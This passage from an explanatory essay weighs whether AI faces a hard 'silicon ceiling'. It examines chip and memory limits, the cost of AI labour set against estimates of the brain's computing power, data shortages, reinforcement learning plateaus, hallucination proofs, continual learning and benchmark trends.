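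Both men work for companies that profit from this kind of optimism, but the low utilisation figures are plausible. Some of the waste comes from the memory problem Dettmers describes, since arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for data. Better software can reduce the waiting by sharing each read among more users, but moving data will still take time and energy. The gains are also finite, because going from 20% utilisation to 100% gives a factor of five and leaves no room for further improvement. Fu therefore has a good argument that the limit is further away than Dettmers says, but not that there is no limit.

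Dettmers and Fu disagree less about how useful existing systems are. In their January 2026 debate, summarised in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, 2026), Dettmers advised people to use AI agents or be left behind. Fu said agents could already help with the low-level code that controls AI chips, which he called the "final boss" of programming.

### Chips, prices and models since the forecast

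Dettmers's one or two years run from December 2025 to the end of 2026 or 2027, so part of his forecast can't be checked yet. Past trends in chips partly support it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared three generations of Nvidia's AI servers, launched in about 2017, 2020 and 2023. Transistors per dollar doubled between the first and second generations, then stopped rising. Operations per dollar rose about eightfold over the whole period, but a factor of two came from a feature for skipping zeros, which many models can't use. TSMC, which makes the chips, fitted 74% to 88% more transistors into the same area with each of several earlier manufacturing generations. For the next two, it forecast gains of only 30% and then a little over 10%.

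The B200 chip joins two large pieces of silicon, each about as big as the single piece in its predecessor, the H100. At 16-bit precision, each piece is only about 14% faster than an H100. Most of the remaining improvement comes from doubling the silicon, using numbers with fewer bits and adding faster memory.

The next generation, Rubin, is harder to reconcile with the claim that significant improvements are over. Nvidia began shipping it in August 2026. According to Nvidia's published figures, each chip has nearly three times the memory speed of a B200 and is several times as fast on 4-bit numbers, but less than twice as fast on 16-bit numbers. It also draws considerably more power. Dettmers had allowed for better memory, but his argument centred on memory speed as the bottleneck, so a nearly threefold gain is significant.

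The price of AI output has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the lowest price of a model that scores about as well on a broad test of knowledge as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That price fell 280-fold, from $20 per million word fragments in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Chips can't have improved nearly that much in two years, so most of the saving must have come from smaller models, better software and competition. The best models stayed expensive, but these figures show that the cost of a task that needs only a fixed level of performance can keep falling when chips improve slowly.

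Capability has also kept rising. Dettmers had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose through September 2026 at about its earlier pace. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Huang's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Fu had said that models trained on clusters of that size had yet to be released. Huang sells the chips, so his declaration that AGI had arrived carries little weight, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from hardware.

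Dettmers had also made a similar forecast before. A reader's comment on Byrnes's *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021) quotes Dettmers's prediction that computers would hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. Models have improved enormously since. That mistake is a reason to doubt the dates in his new forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

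His argument about money is stronger. Oracle reportedly planned to spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Grace Blackwell chips for an OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, or about $100,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $10 billion, a million would cost $100 billion, and ten million would cost $1 trillion. Owners can reuse chips for many training runs, and prices may fall, but investors could hardly pay for more than one or two further tenfold increases soon. Physics would allow far more computation. A hundred thousand B200s running at 20% utilisation for three months would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Erdil and Besiroglu's annual limit for the Earth is more than ten trillion times larger.

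### The price of one brain-hour

For an AI worker to replace people widely, it has to cost no more than they do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a threshold of $25 an hour. They calculate with the H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second if everything goes well. The cheapest cloud rental they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, and they assume $2.50 for very large users. How many chips one worker needs depends on how much computing a brain does:

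| FLOP/s to match one brain | H100 chips | Cost per hour | Electricity per hour | Multiple of $25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $25 | $1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,500 | $100 | 100 |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $2.5 million | $100,000 | 100,000 |

The first row is close to Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, from his 2020 review of the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If he is right, hardware has been cheap enough for years and the missing part is software. Erdil and Besiroglu use a different method and get a similar result of about $15,000 a year, or $1.70 an hour, for a machine that works around the clock. Neither figure includes the cost of a robot body.

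Fu's utilisation figures raise the cost in the first row. If software uses only 20% of each chip's arithmetic capacity, matching one brain takes five H100s and costs $12.50 an hour. At 5%, it takes 20 chips and costs $50 an hour, twice the threshold. At a brain estimate of 10¹⁵, AI workers are therefore affordable only if engineers can keep utilisation reasonably high.

The last two rows are Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own range for the brain. If chips kept getting 26% more operations per dollar each year, roughly the trend from 2006 to 2021, the cost would take about 40 years to fall from $250,000 an hour to $25, or 50 years from $2.5 million. They expect slower progress, with operations per dollar improving only 10 to 100 times by 2043. After including their uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs, they estimate a 16% chance of meeting the threshold by then. They don't argue for a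 permanent limit, and they say AGI is likely eventually.

If, however, chips stopped improving for good after a hundredfold gain and AI needed 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, an hour of its work would cost between $2,500 and $25,000. A few American lawyers charge $2,500 an hour, but nurses earn far less. People would keep most of their jobs because machines would cost too much, even though the machines could do the work. Matching the million H100s in the bottom row is also no longer impossible. At full speed, the 400,000 chips planned for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene would do roughly 10²¹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, enough to run one AI worker on the highest estimate.

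### Why estimates of the brain differ a millionfold

Researchers can't measure a brain's computing power directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. They have to decide which parts of a neuron's activity matter and estimate how many operations would reproduce them. Carlsmith used four methods. He counted neurons and estimated the work each one does, compared parts of the brain with computers doing similar tasks, calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and looked at how much information passes between neurons. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise them, the results range from about 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

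The lowest figures treat each synapse, a connection between two neurons, as doing one operation whenever a signal arrives. With 10¹⁵ synapses and about one signal a second, that gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two corrections:

- **Complexity.** In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to copy the output of a single detailed neuron, and it took about 1,000 artificial units. This multiplies the estimate by 1,000.
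- **Timing.** A neuron has to "decide" whether to fire even when it stays silent, and it can fire about 100 times a second. This multiplies the estimate by another 100.

Together, the two corrections raise an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰, and one of 10¹⁶ to 10²¹. Both are debatable. The first assumes that everything the artificial network had to copy matters to the brain's performance, and that no simpler program could do the same job. The second assumes that a computer must recalculate a neuron's state at every moment, but it might be able to skip most of the moments in which nothing changes.

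In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more by multiplying together the numbers of neurons, synapses, branches on each neuron and recent moments that might still affect it. Byrnes objects that this counts a separate operation for every combination of a synapse and a branch, although most synapses are not on the branch in question. A program could process the synapses first and then pass a summary along each branch, so the numbers of synapses and branches should be added instead of multiplied. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes a factor of 25 for past moments, and skip inactive synapses, which are the majority, to save roughly another factor of ten. Together, these changes lower the estimate by a factor of about 50,000, to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

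Byrnes warns that he is arguing against Dettmers's number, not offering his own estimate. At $2.50 for each 10¹⁵, it would still cost about $50 an hour, which shows how sensitive the conclusion is. In December 2025 he added a note that he was more confident than ever in this part of his reply.

In the 2015 post, Dettmers had called even 10²¹ an underestimate, because proteins inside neurons also process information and neurons change which genes they use. These processes probably matter for learning, but a computer may be able to match what they achieve without simulating them in detail. Simulating every electron moving through a pocket calculator's transistors, for example, would take far more computing than adding two numbers does.

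Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, provides a check on the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. At body temperature, a brain using 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If it did 10²¹ conventional operations a second, it could erase only about seven bits per operation, far fewer than an ordinary circuit erases when it multiplies two 16-bit numbers. It seems unlikely that warm, noisy cells come so close to a physical limit. The figure of 10²¹ makes more sense as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate neurons on a digital computer, which could be much more than is needed to do the same job in another way.

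### Matching a worker without matching a brain

The forum essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computing power as a good upper bound on what AGI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less sure, and they give several reasons why AGI might need less. A brain uses billions of neurons for arithmetic that a few thousand transistors could do. A call-centre worker's brain also keeps her sense of smell and athletic reflexes running while she talks on the phone, and a machine doing her job could leave these out. The machine could also start from words instead of working them out from raw sound and light.

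Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that AI might need more computing power than a brain, because evolution had a very long time to make brains efficient. Engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis, and the first machines to do a job are often clumsy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore spread their estimate evenly from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. This range is so wide that readers can infer little from the 16% figure about any particular possibility within it.

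Existing models are evidence for the lower estimates, at least for office work. DeepSeek-V3, a model whose design is public, can translate a letter or write a short program about as well as many people paid to do so. It uses 37 billion connection strengths for each word fragment, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. At 50 fragments a second, faster than anyone types, it needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is less than half a percent of even the 10¹⁵ estimate, and at most a ten-millionth of any figure in the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders prefer.

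This is good evidence that some paid tasks take far less computing than a brain performs. It doesn't show how much the remaining tasks would take, since those may be the ones where a brain's extra capacity matters. Models that "think" before answering also use much more computing, because they write thousands of extra fragments of text or try many answers at once. A nurse's work includes continuously interpreting touch, sight and movement, which may be closer to what most of a brain is for.

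### Power and memory shortages

The memory problem Dettmers describes is that moving data takes time and energy, which more factories wouldn't change. In 2025 chip buyers began to face a different problem, a shortage of memory chips. That October the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold essentially all its output for 2026. A new memory factory takes years to build, so buyers may have to wait, but high prices give manufacturers good reason to build more.

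Electricity has caused similar delays. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough buildings with power ready for them. Power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than data centres. The price of electricity is less of an obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of running an older Nvidia chip, so doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by only about a tenth.

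Shortages like these slow the growth of computing power until supply catches up. They would limit it permanently only if supply stopped growing for good. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show that the difficulty of making enough chips depends heavily on the brain estimate. Manufacturing would be easy if AI workers needed only about 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, but if they needed a billion, finding the investment by 2043 would be nearly impossible. Energy itself is not comparably scarce, since people use only about 0.01% of what reaches the Earth from the sun, according to Erdil and Besiroglu.

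Even a permanent cap on power would mainly limit how many AI workers could run at once. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, that much electricity could run enough B200 chips at full speed for about 100 million AI workers if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 100 if each needed 10²¹ FLOP/s.

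## Limits of present training methods

Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word fragment in a vast collection of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and a program adjusts the network's connection strengths to make successful attempts more likely.

More computing power would be of little use if this training could never bring AI up to the level of work that employers pay people to do. Critics have given several reasons why this might be so. Each reason, if correct, describes a method limit, which would lead to a silicon ceiling only if every other way of building AI shared it. Researchers got past an earlier method limit when they stopped writing rules for recognising objects and trained networks on examples instead.

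### Learning from people who make mistakes

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that a network trained to imitate people can't outdo them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They selected games between weaker players from about a billion on the website Lichess, and trained small networks to predict the next character in the written record. The networks received only this text, without a board or the rules. One was trained only on players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against a chess engine.

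The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. The first was therefore about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, and a player with that advantage should take about 95% of the points.

The result depended on how the networks chose their moves. A network assigns a probability to every possible move. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it reproduces the players' blunders too, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting it can't beat the best player in its data. If it always picks the most likely move, it in effect takes a vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes a different blunder. A network that picks moves as often as the players do will find the best move 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move will find it every time.

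A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. The third network did no better than the players whose games it was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in those games. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation alone can produce a grandmaster.

Systems that practise against themselves can go much further, as AlphaZero did in chess. Sublime (2024) thinks neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, but in *The AI Race* he describes how AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also learned without human games and surprised Go champions with moves nobody had played before. The video game StarCraft II was harder because it allows so many actions, and DeepMind had to train its program AlphaStar on human games before letting it practise against itself. AlphaStar found strategies new to top players, but according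 to Sublime it couldn't adapt to maps it hadn't trained on, which even a weak human player can do.

Self-play works when a program can determine who has won and can easily play millions of games. Nursing has no equally clear measure of success, and no hospital would let a machine learn by trial and error on its patients. So imitation is not a general limit, but self-play, the best-known way past it, is much harder to use in some jobs than others.

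Genewein and colleagues mention a less obvious problem with imitation, which is that records of what people did often leave out why they did it. Suppose a network learns from the notes of nurses who gave an antidote after seeing signs of poisoning but didn't write down the signs. Every patient in the notes who got the antidote had been poisoned. If the network later gives the antidote by mistake, it may treat its own action as evidence that the patient was poisoned. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help. The network would need better records, or practice with feedback on the results of its own actions.

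### Running out of human text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion word fragments of public human text worth training on, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta had just trained its model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, and the largest training sets were growing roughly two and a half times a year. At that rate, a training set would grow from 15 trillion to 300 trillion in just over three years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

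Developers can also train models on AI-generated text, though doing this carelessly makes the models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each generation of a model trains only on the output of the one before, rare facts and phrasings disappear first and the text eventually turns into nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it.

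Generated data can teach a model new things if something checks it. For its program AlphaGeometry, DeepMind generated 100 million geometry examples whose proofs were correct by construction, and used no human proofs. The trained system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medallist. Genewein and colleagues describe a more general method, in which a model uses extra computing on a problem, developers keep the best answers, and the next model learns to give such answers without the extra computing. They think that if this works widely, a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it.

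Reinforcement learning works best for tasks with answers that a program can check. Nobody has a program that can reliably check whether a letter to a bereaved family is kind. For work like that, developers will need human judgements, which cost more and take longer to collect.

People also show that it is possible to learn from far less text. Someone who hears 10 million words a year has heard 200 million by the age of 20, while Llama 3's training set was tens of thousands of times larger. The comparison is imperfect, because people also learn from their senses and are born with brains that evolution has shaped. But it does mean that running out of text would limit today's inefficient training methods without limiting learning in general.

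### Reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning needs no new text, only tasks with results that a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure what it gains. In most of their experiments they trained a network with 8 billion connection strengths on maths problems, then tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

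*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the success rate after an amount of computing *C*, and *R*₀ is the rate at the start. *A* is the asymptote, *M* is the amount of computing needed for half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The best recipe had an asymptote of 0.61. Suppose a network with that asymptote starts at 0.30, *M* is 2,000 hours and *B* is 2. The success rate is about 0.46 after 2,000 hours, 0.55 after 4,000, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.605 after 16,000. The last doubling takes another 8,000 hours and adds little more than one percentage point.

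Khatri and colleagues raised this apparent ceiling in several ways. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely raised the asymptote of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the asymptote. So did a larger network, which overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. The formula describes one network trained on one set of problems, and its asymptote changes when either changes.

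The formula also assumes a plateau. That is reasonable, since no success rate can pass 100%, but it makes the plateau's height hard to judge from early results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with one that rises by the same amount each time computing doubles and never levels off. Over the first 200 steps of training, the two were often almost impossible to tell apart. When training continued to step 350, a network trained only on maths stayed closer to the curve without a plateau, while one trained on maths and programming levelled off. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half, but only for problems like the ones in training.

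### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning might only make a network better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a long dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave networks many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Networks trained with reinforcement learning did better than the "base" networks they started from when given one attempt, but worse when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, with 128 attempts, a base network solved about 9% more of the problems than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning.

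An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the network much more reliable on problem A, but it also removed the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B. Lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the networks' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On 24 of 25 school maths problems that the base network rarely solved, it produced at least one solution with sound reasoning.

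New abilities are hard to learn through reinforcement learning because its common forms compare a network's attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got round this by starting each of three rounds of training with about 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of the network's ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. However, the new ideas came from a teacher. The developers of the most advanced models have no better model to supply the solutions, so they would need people to write them.

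In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained networks without a teacher. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game, so that no network could have seen solutions in its training data. A small network failed all 128 attempts at one family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues first gave it partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it solved less than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. In separate tasks about bouncing balls, networks learned to handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but still did badly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

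Later studies suggest that both sides were right about different cases. Cheng and colleagues found that training a network on maths raised its success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle it had rarely solved before, but lowered the rate on a maths competition. About 13% of the trained network's answers used a strategy missing from 16 of the base network's answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base network uses once in 100 answers would usually be missing from 16.

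Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains the conflict by asking whether the base network can do each part of the task separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, reinforcement learning makes the solution more reliable. If it can do the parts but never puts them together, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward. If it can't do the parts, it needs training on those first.

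The middle case is the most disputed. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network that knew two operations could learn, through reinforcement learning, to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this kind of training helped only when the network had already seen some combined problems. Qu also found that three small networks that knew every part could not solve combined problems until they had seen a modest number of examples. The largest models may behave differently.

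The dispute matters less for paid work than it might seem. A hospital can't use a system that finds the right dose once in 256 attempts, so making a rare success reliable is very useful even if it adds no new ability. If the base network does set the limit, developers can train a better base network.

### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, has a well-known argument that language models can't handle long tasks. A model writes one fragment at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of getting through *n* steps is:

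*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Cutting the error rate helps only in proportion, so a model with a tenth of the errors can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

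The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a model corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%. It could also try each step three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, two or more attempts go wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. Hospitals do something similar when they have a second nurse check a dangerous drug.

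In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong one would have spoiled the result. They finished without an error by asking for each move several times and accepting an answer only when it came up sufficiently more often than any other.

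The models were also told which strategy to follow, and each move was a small, separate question. Most jobs don't divide up so neatly. Voting fails when the attempts share a misunderstanding, as it did for the chess players who all made the same mistake. Checking comes too late if a machine has already given the wrong drug. LeCun's arithmetic therefore applies to mistakes that a system can't detect or undo. The lengthening time horizons of AI systems suggest that such mistakes are becoming rarer, at least in programming.

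### What the hallucination proofs show

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. There are two kinds of proof that models must hallucinate, and people often cite them as if they showed that models can never be reliable.

In 2024, Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that every possible language model gets at least one question wrong. They number all the possible models and construct a list of questions in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. The same argument covers any computer program, and it would cover people as well if a computer can simulate a brain. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong, or whether the questions it gets wrong will come up at work.

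Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that if a training set mentions such a birthday only once, a network that has learned to imitate the text will often produce a plausible date instead of the right one. In a 2025 example from Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once.

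The proofs that language models must hallucinate apply to models that answer every question. A program that answers ten questions from a table and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three, guessing would help only when the model was more than 75% sure. A model can also look up facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday. The proofs rule out a model that knows everything and never errs, but employers don't require that of people.

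### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining skills and knowledge while working, without losing old ones. A new nurse, for example, learns in her first month where the ward keeps its supplies, which doctor prefers a phone call and which patients hide their pain. Most AI models can't fully do this. Their connection strengths stay fixed after training, and what they pick up in one conversation is gone in the next unless a program saves it.

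When a model is trained further on new material, the changes that store a new skill can damage old ones. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 to imitate solutions to maths problems, and its scores fell on every kind of task they tested outside maths. Reinforcement learning did less harm, but it also lowered some scores.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT have offered an explanation for the difference. They found that a model forgets more when training pushes its answers further from the ones it would have given before. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, so it tends to change the model less than training it to copy someone else's answers.

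In January 2026 Shenfeld and another group of colleagues used this idea to teach models from examples. One copy of the model sees a worked example and acts as a teacher to a second copy that doesn't. The second copy writes its own answers, and training moves them towards what the teacher would have written. With this method, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. But this was in a laboratory, and a nurse picks up far more skills in a year on a ward.

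Companies can also work around the problem by having a model keep notes and search them later. Genewein and colleagues say that some people count this as continual learning in a broad sense, even though the model's connection strengths never change. Notes work well for recording where the ward keeps its supplies, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as how firmly to hold a frail patient. A company could instead retrain its models every few months on records of their work, if its customers allowed it.

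If AI systems cannot learn on the job, people would stay ahead in work that depends on long experience of one place. But there is no estimate of the point at which this limit should stop progress, as there is for the data shortage. Genewein and colleagues list it as a large open problem that many researchers are trying to solve without abandoning present methods.

### The abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI* describes another limit, the abstraction barrier, proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. The idea is that AI trained on human writing inherits human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model, lacking calculus and the idea of universal gravitation, could reason its way to general relativity. On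 this view, AI does so well on benchmarks because they test ideas people have already worked out.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because no individual scholar of that time could have developed general relativity either. Developing it took many people more than two centuries of experiments and arguments. A fair comparison would let many models run experiments, write up their results and learn from one another for just as long.

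Some evidence also suggests that networks can form concepts that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero that don't appear in human chess and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that involved those ideas. Since AlphaZero learned by self-play, this supports the view that the source of the data matters. But chess is much simpler than physics, where new ideas have to be tested against the real world.

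Lerchner goes further, arguing that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an agent that has experiences and connects symbols to the physical world. His argument resembles Searle's and Seth's views about consciousness, but it leads to a prediction about performance. If he is right, attaching cameras and robot arms to a computer would not be enough for it to discover such concepts. But nobody has shown why a system that measures things and tests its predictions would also need to have experiences.

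Even if the barrier exists, it would affect only a small part of paid work. A few scientists are paid to develop new concepts, but nurses, accountants and most engineers use existing ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might hold a single AI system at about human level, but that large groups of systems could still exceed that level.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks researchers should stop relying on language models to reach human-level AI. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through her eyes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data as text, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting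 in it, and that text leaves out most of this knowledge.

He proposed a different design in 2022. Applied to a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, it would work like this:

1. One part of the system turns the camera image into a short summary of what matters, such as where the cup and the shelf are.
2. A "world model" predicts how that summary would change after each action the robot might take.
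3. Another part scores the predicted results, with penalties for outcomes such as a broken cup.
4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the best score, carries out the first one and looks again.

The world model learns mainly from video. It predicts a summary of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. In 2025 Meta released a version called V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots controlled by the model, in laboratories that were not in its training data, picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. This success rate is impressive after so little training on robots, but far below what a job would require.

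LeCun has underestimated language models before. In a 2022 interview he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year. Predicting that the object will move is easier than catching it, so this doesn't refute his point about physical skill. People blind from birth also develop common sense and hold demanding jobs, which suggests that huge amounts of visual data aren't essential, though they do learn through touch and movement.

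Those who expect present methods to be enough reply that developers keep adding what critics say is missing. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, search and the use of other software. Genewein and colleagues agree with critics that enlarging a text predictor alone won't produce AGI, but they think more additions of this kind might bring AI to human level. They don't rule out that some faults, such as hallucination, will need a different approach. Physical Intelligence's robots, which tidied homes they had never seen, run on networks that began as models of language and images.

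AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a stronger claim in a 2025 interview. They said existing algorithms could automate most office work, even if nobody invented better ones, provided companies collected enough data on each task. Both work for Anthropic, which sells language models. Their claim is also hard to test until somebody collects the data, and it doesn't cover the bedside part of nursing.

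The two sides disagree about how much has to change, but neither predicts a silicon ceiling. LeCun expects machines to reach human level eventually, and his design is a large neural network that learns by prediction and runs on ordinary chips.

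## How a ceiling would show in the record of progress

If a silicon ceiling existed, the scores of the best AI systems on some kind of work would flatten below the human level and stay there. Scores can also flatten because developers need more computing power or a better method, or because mistakes in the test keep anyone from scoring higher. A flat stretch would be strong evidence of a ceiling only if it lasted through large increases in computing power, several new methods and several redesigned tests, while people kept scoring higher on the same tests.

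A flat stretch in test scores can look like a ceiling when it only reflects the methods in use, as happened with an older puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, though ordinary people could solve well over half. Models had grown enormously in between, so more computing power alone didn't seem to help. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on some of the public example puzzles and reasoned at length before it answered, scored 76%.

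### Two curves that start out the same

Scores on a test often follow an S-curve such as logistic growth, which can be written as:

score = *L* / (1 + *e*^−(*t* − *m*))

*L* is the ceiling on the score, *t* is the year, and *m* is the year in which the score reaches half the ceiling. Suppose AI has *L* = 60% and *m* = 4.49 on one test, and *L* = 100% and *m* = 5 on another.

| Year | Score with a 60% ceiling | Score with a 100% ceiling |
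|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 49.1% | 73.1% |
| 8 | 58.3% | 95.3% |

If people score 70% on both tests, AI overtakes them on the second test before year 6 but never on the first. In year 3, however, AI's two scores are less than a point apart, and on a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves a score near 11% by about three points.

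More careful measurement would hardly help. Long before year *m*, the 1 in the formula is tiny compared with the other term, so the score is close to *Le*^−*m* multiplied by *e*^*t*. We can therefore estimate only the product *Le*^−*m* from early scores, and it is 0.673 for the first curve and 0.674 for the second. A low ceiling that AI approaches soon can produce nearly the same early scores as a high one that it approaches later.

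Real scores are harder to interpret than these because nobody knows in advance how steep the curve is or whether it is an S-curve. Researchers had the same trouble using early results to predict where reinforcement learning would level off.

### What the main benchmarks show

The table gives an early score and a later one for five well-known measures.

| Measure | Human level | Early best | Later best |
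|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | about 60% for an average person | under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | people can solve all of them | 0.5%, spring 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths) | not measured | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
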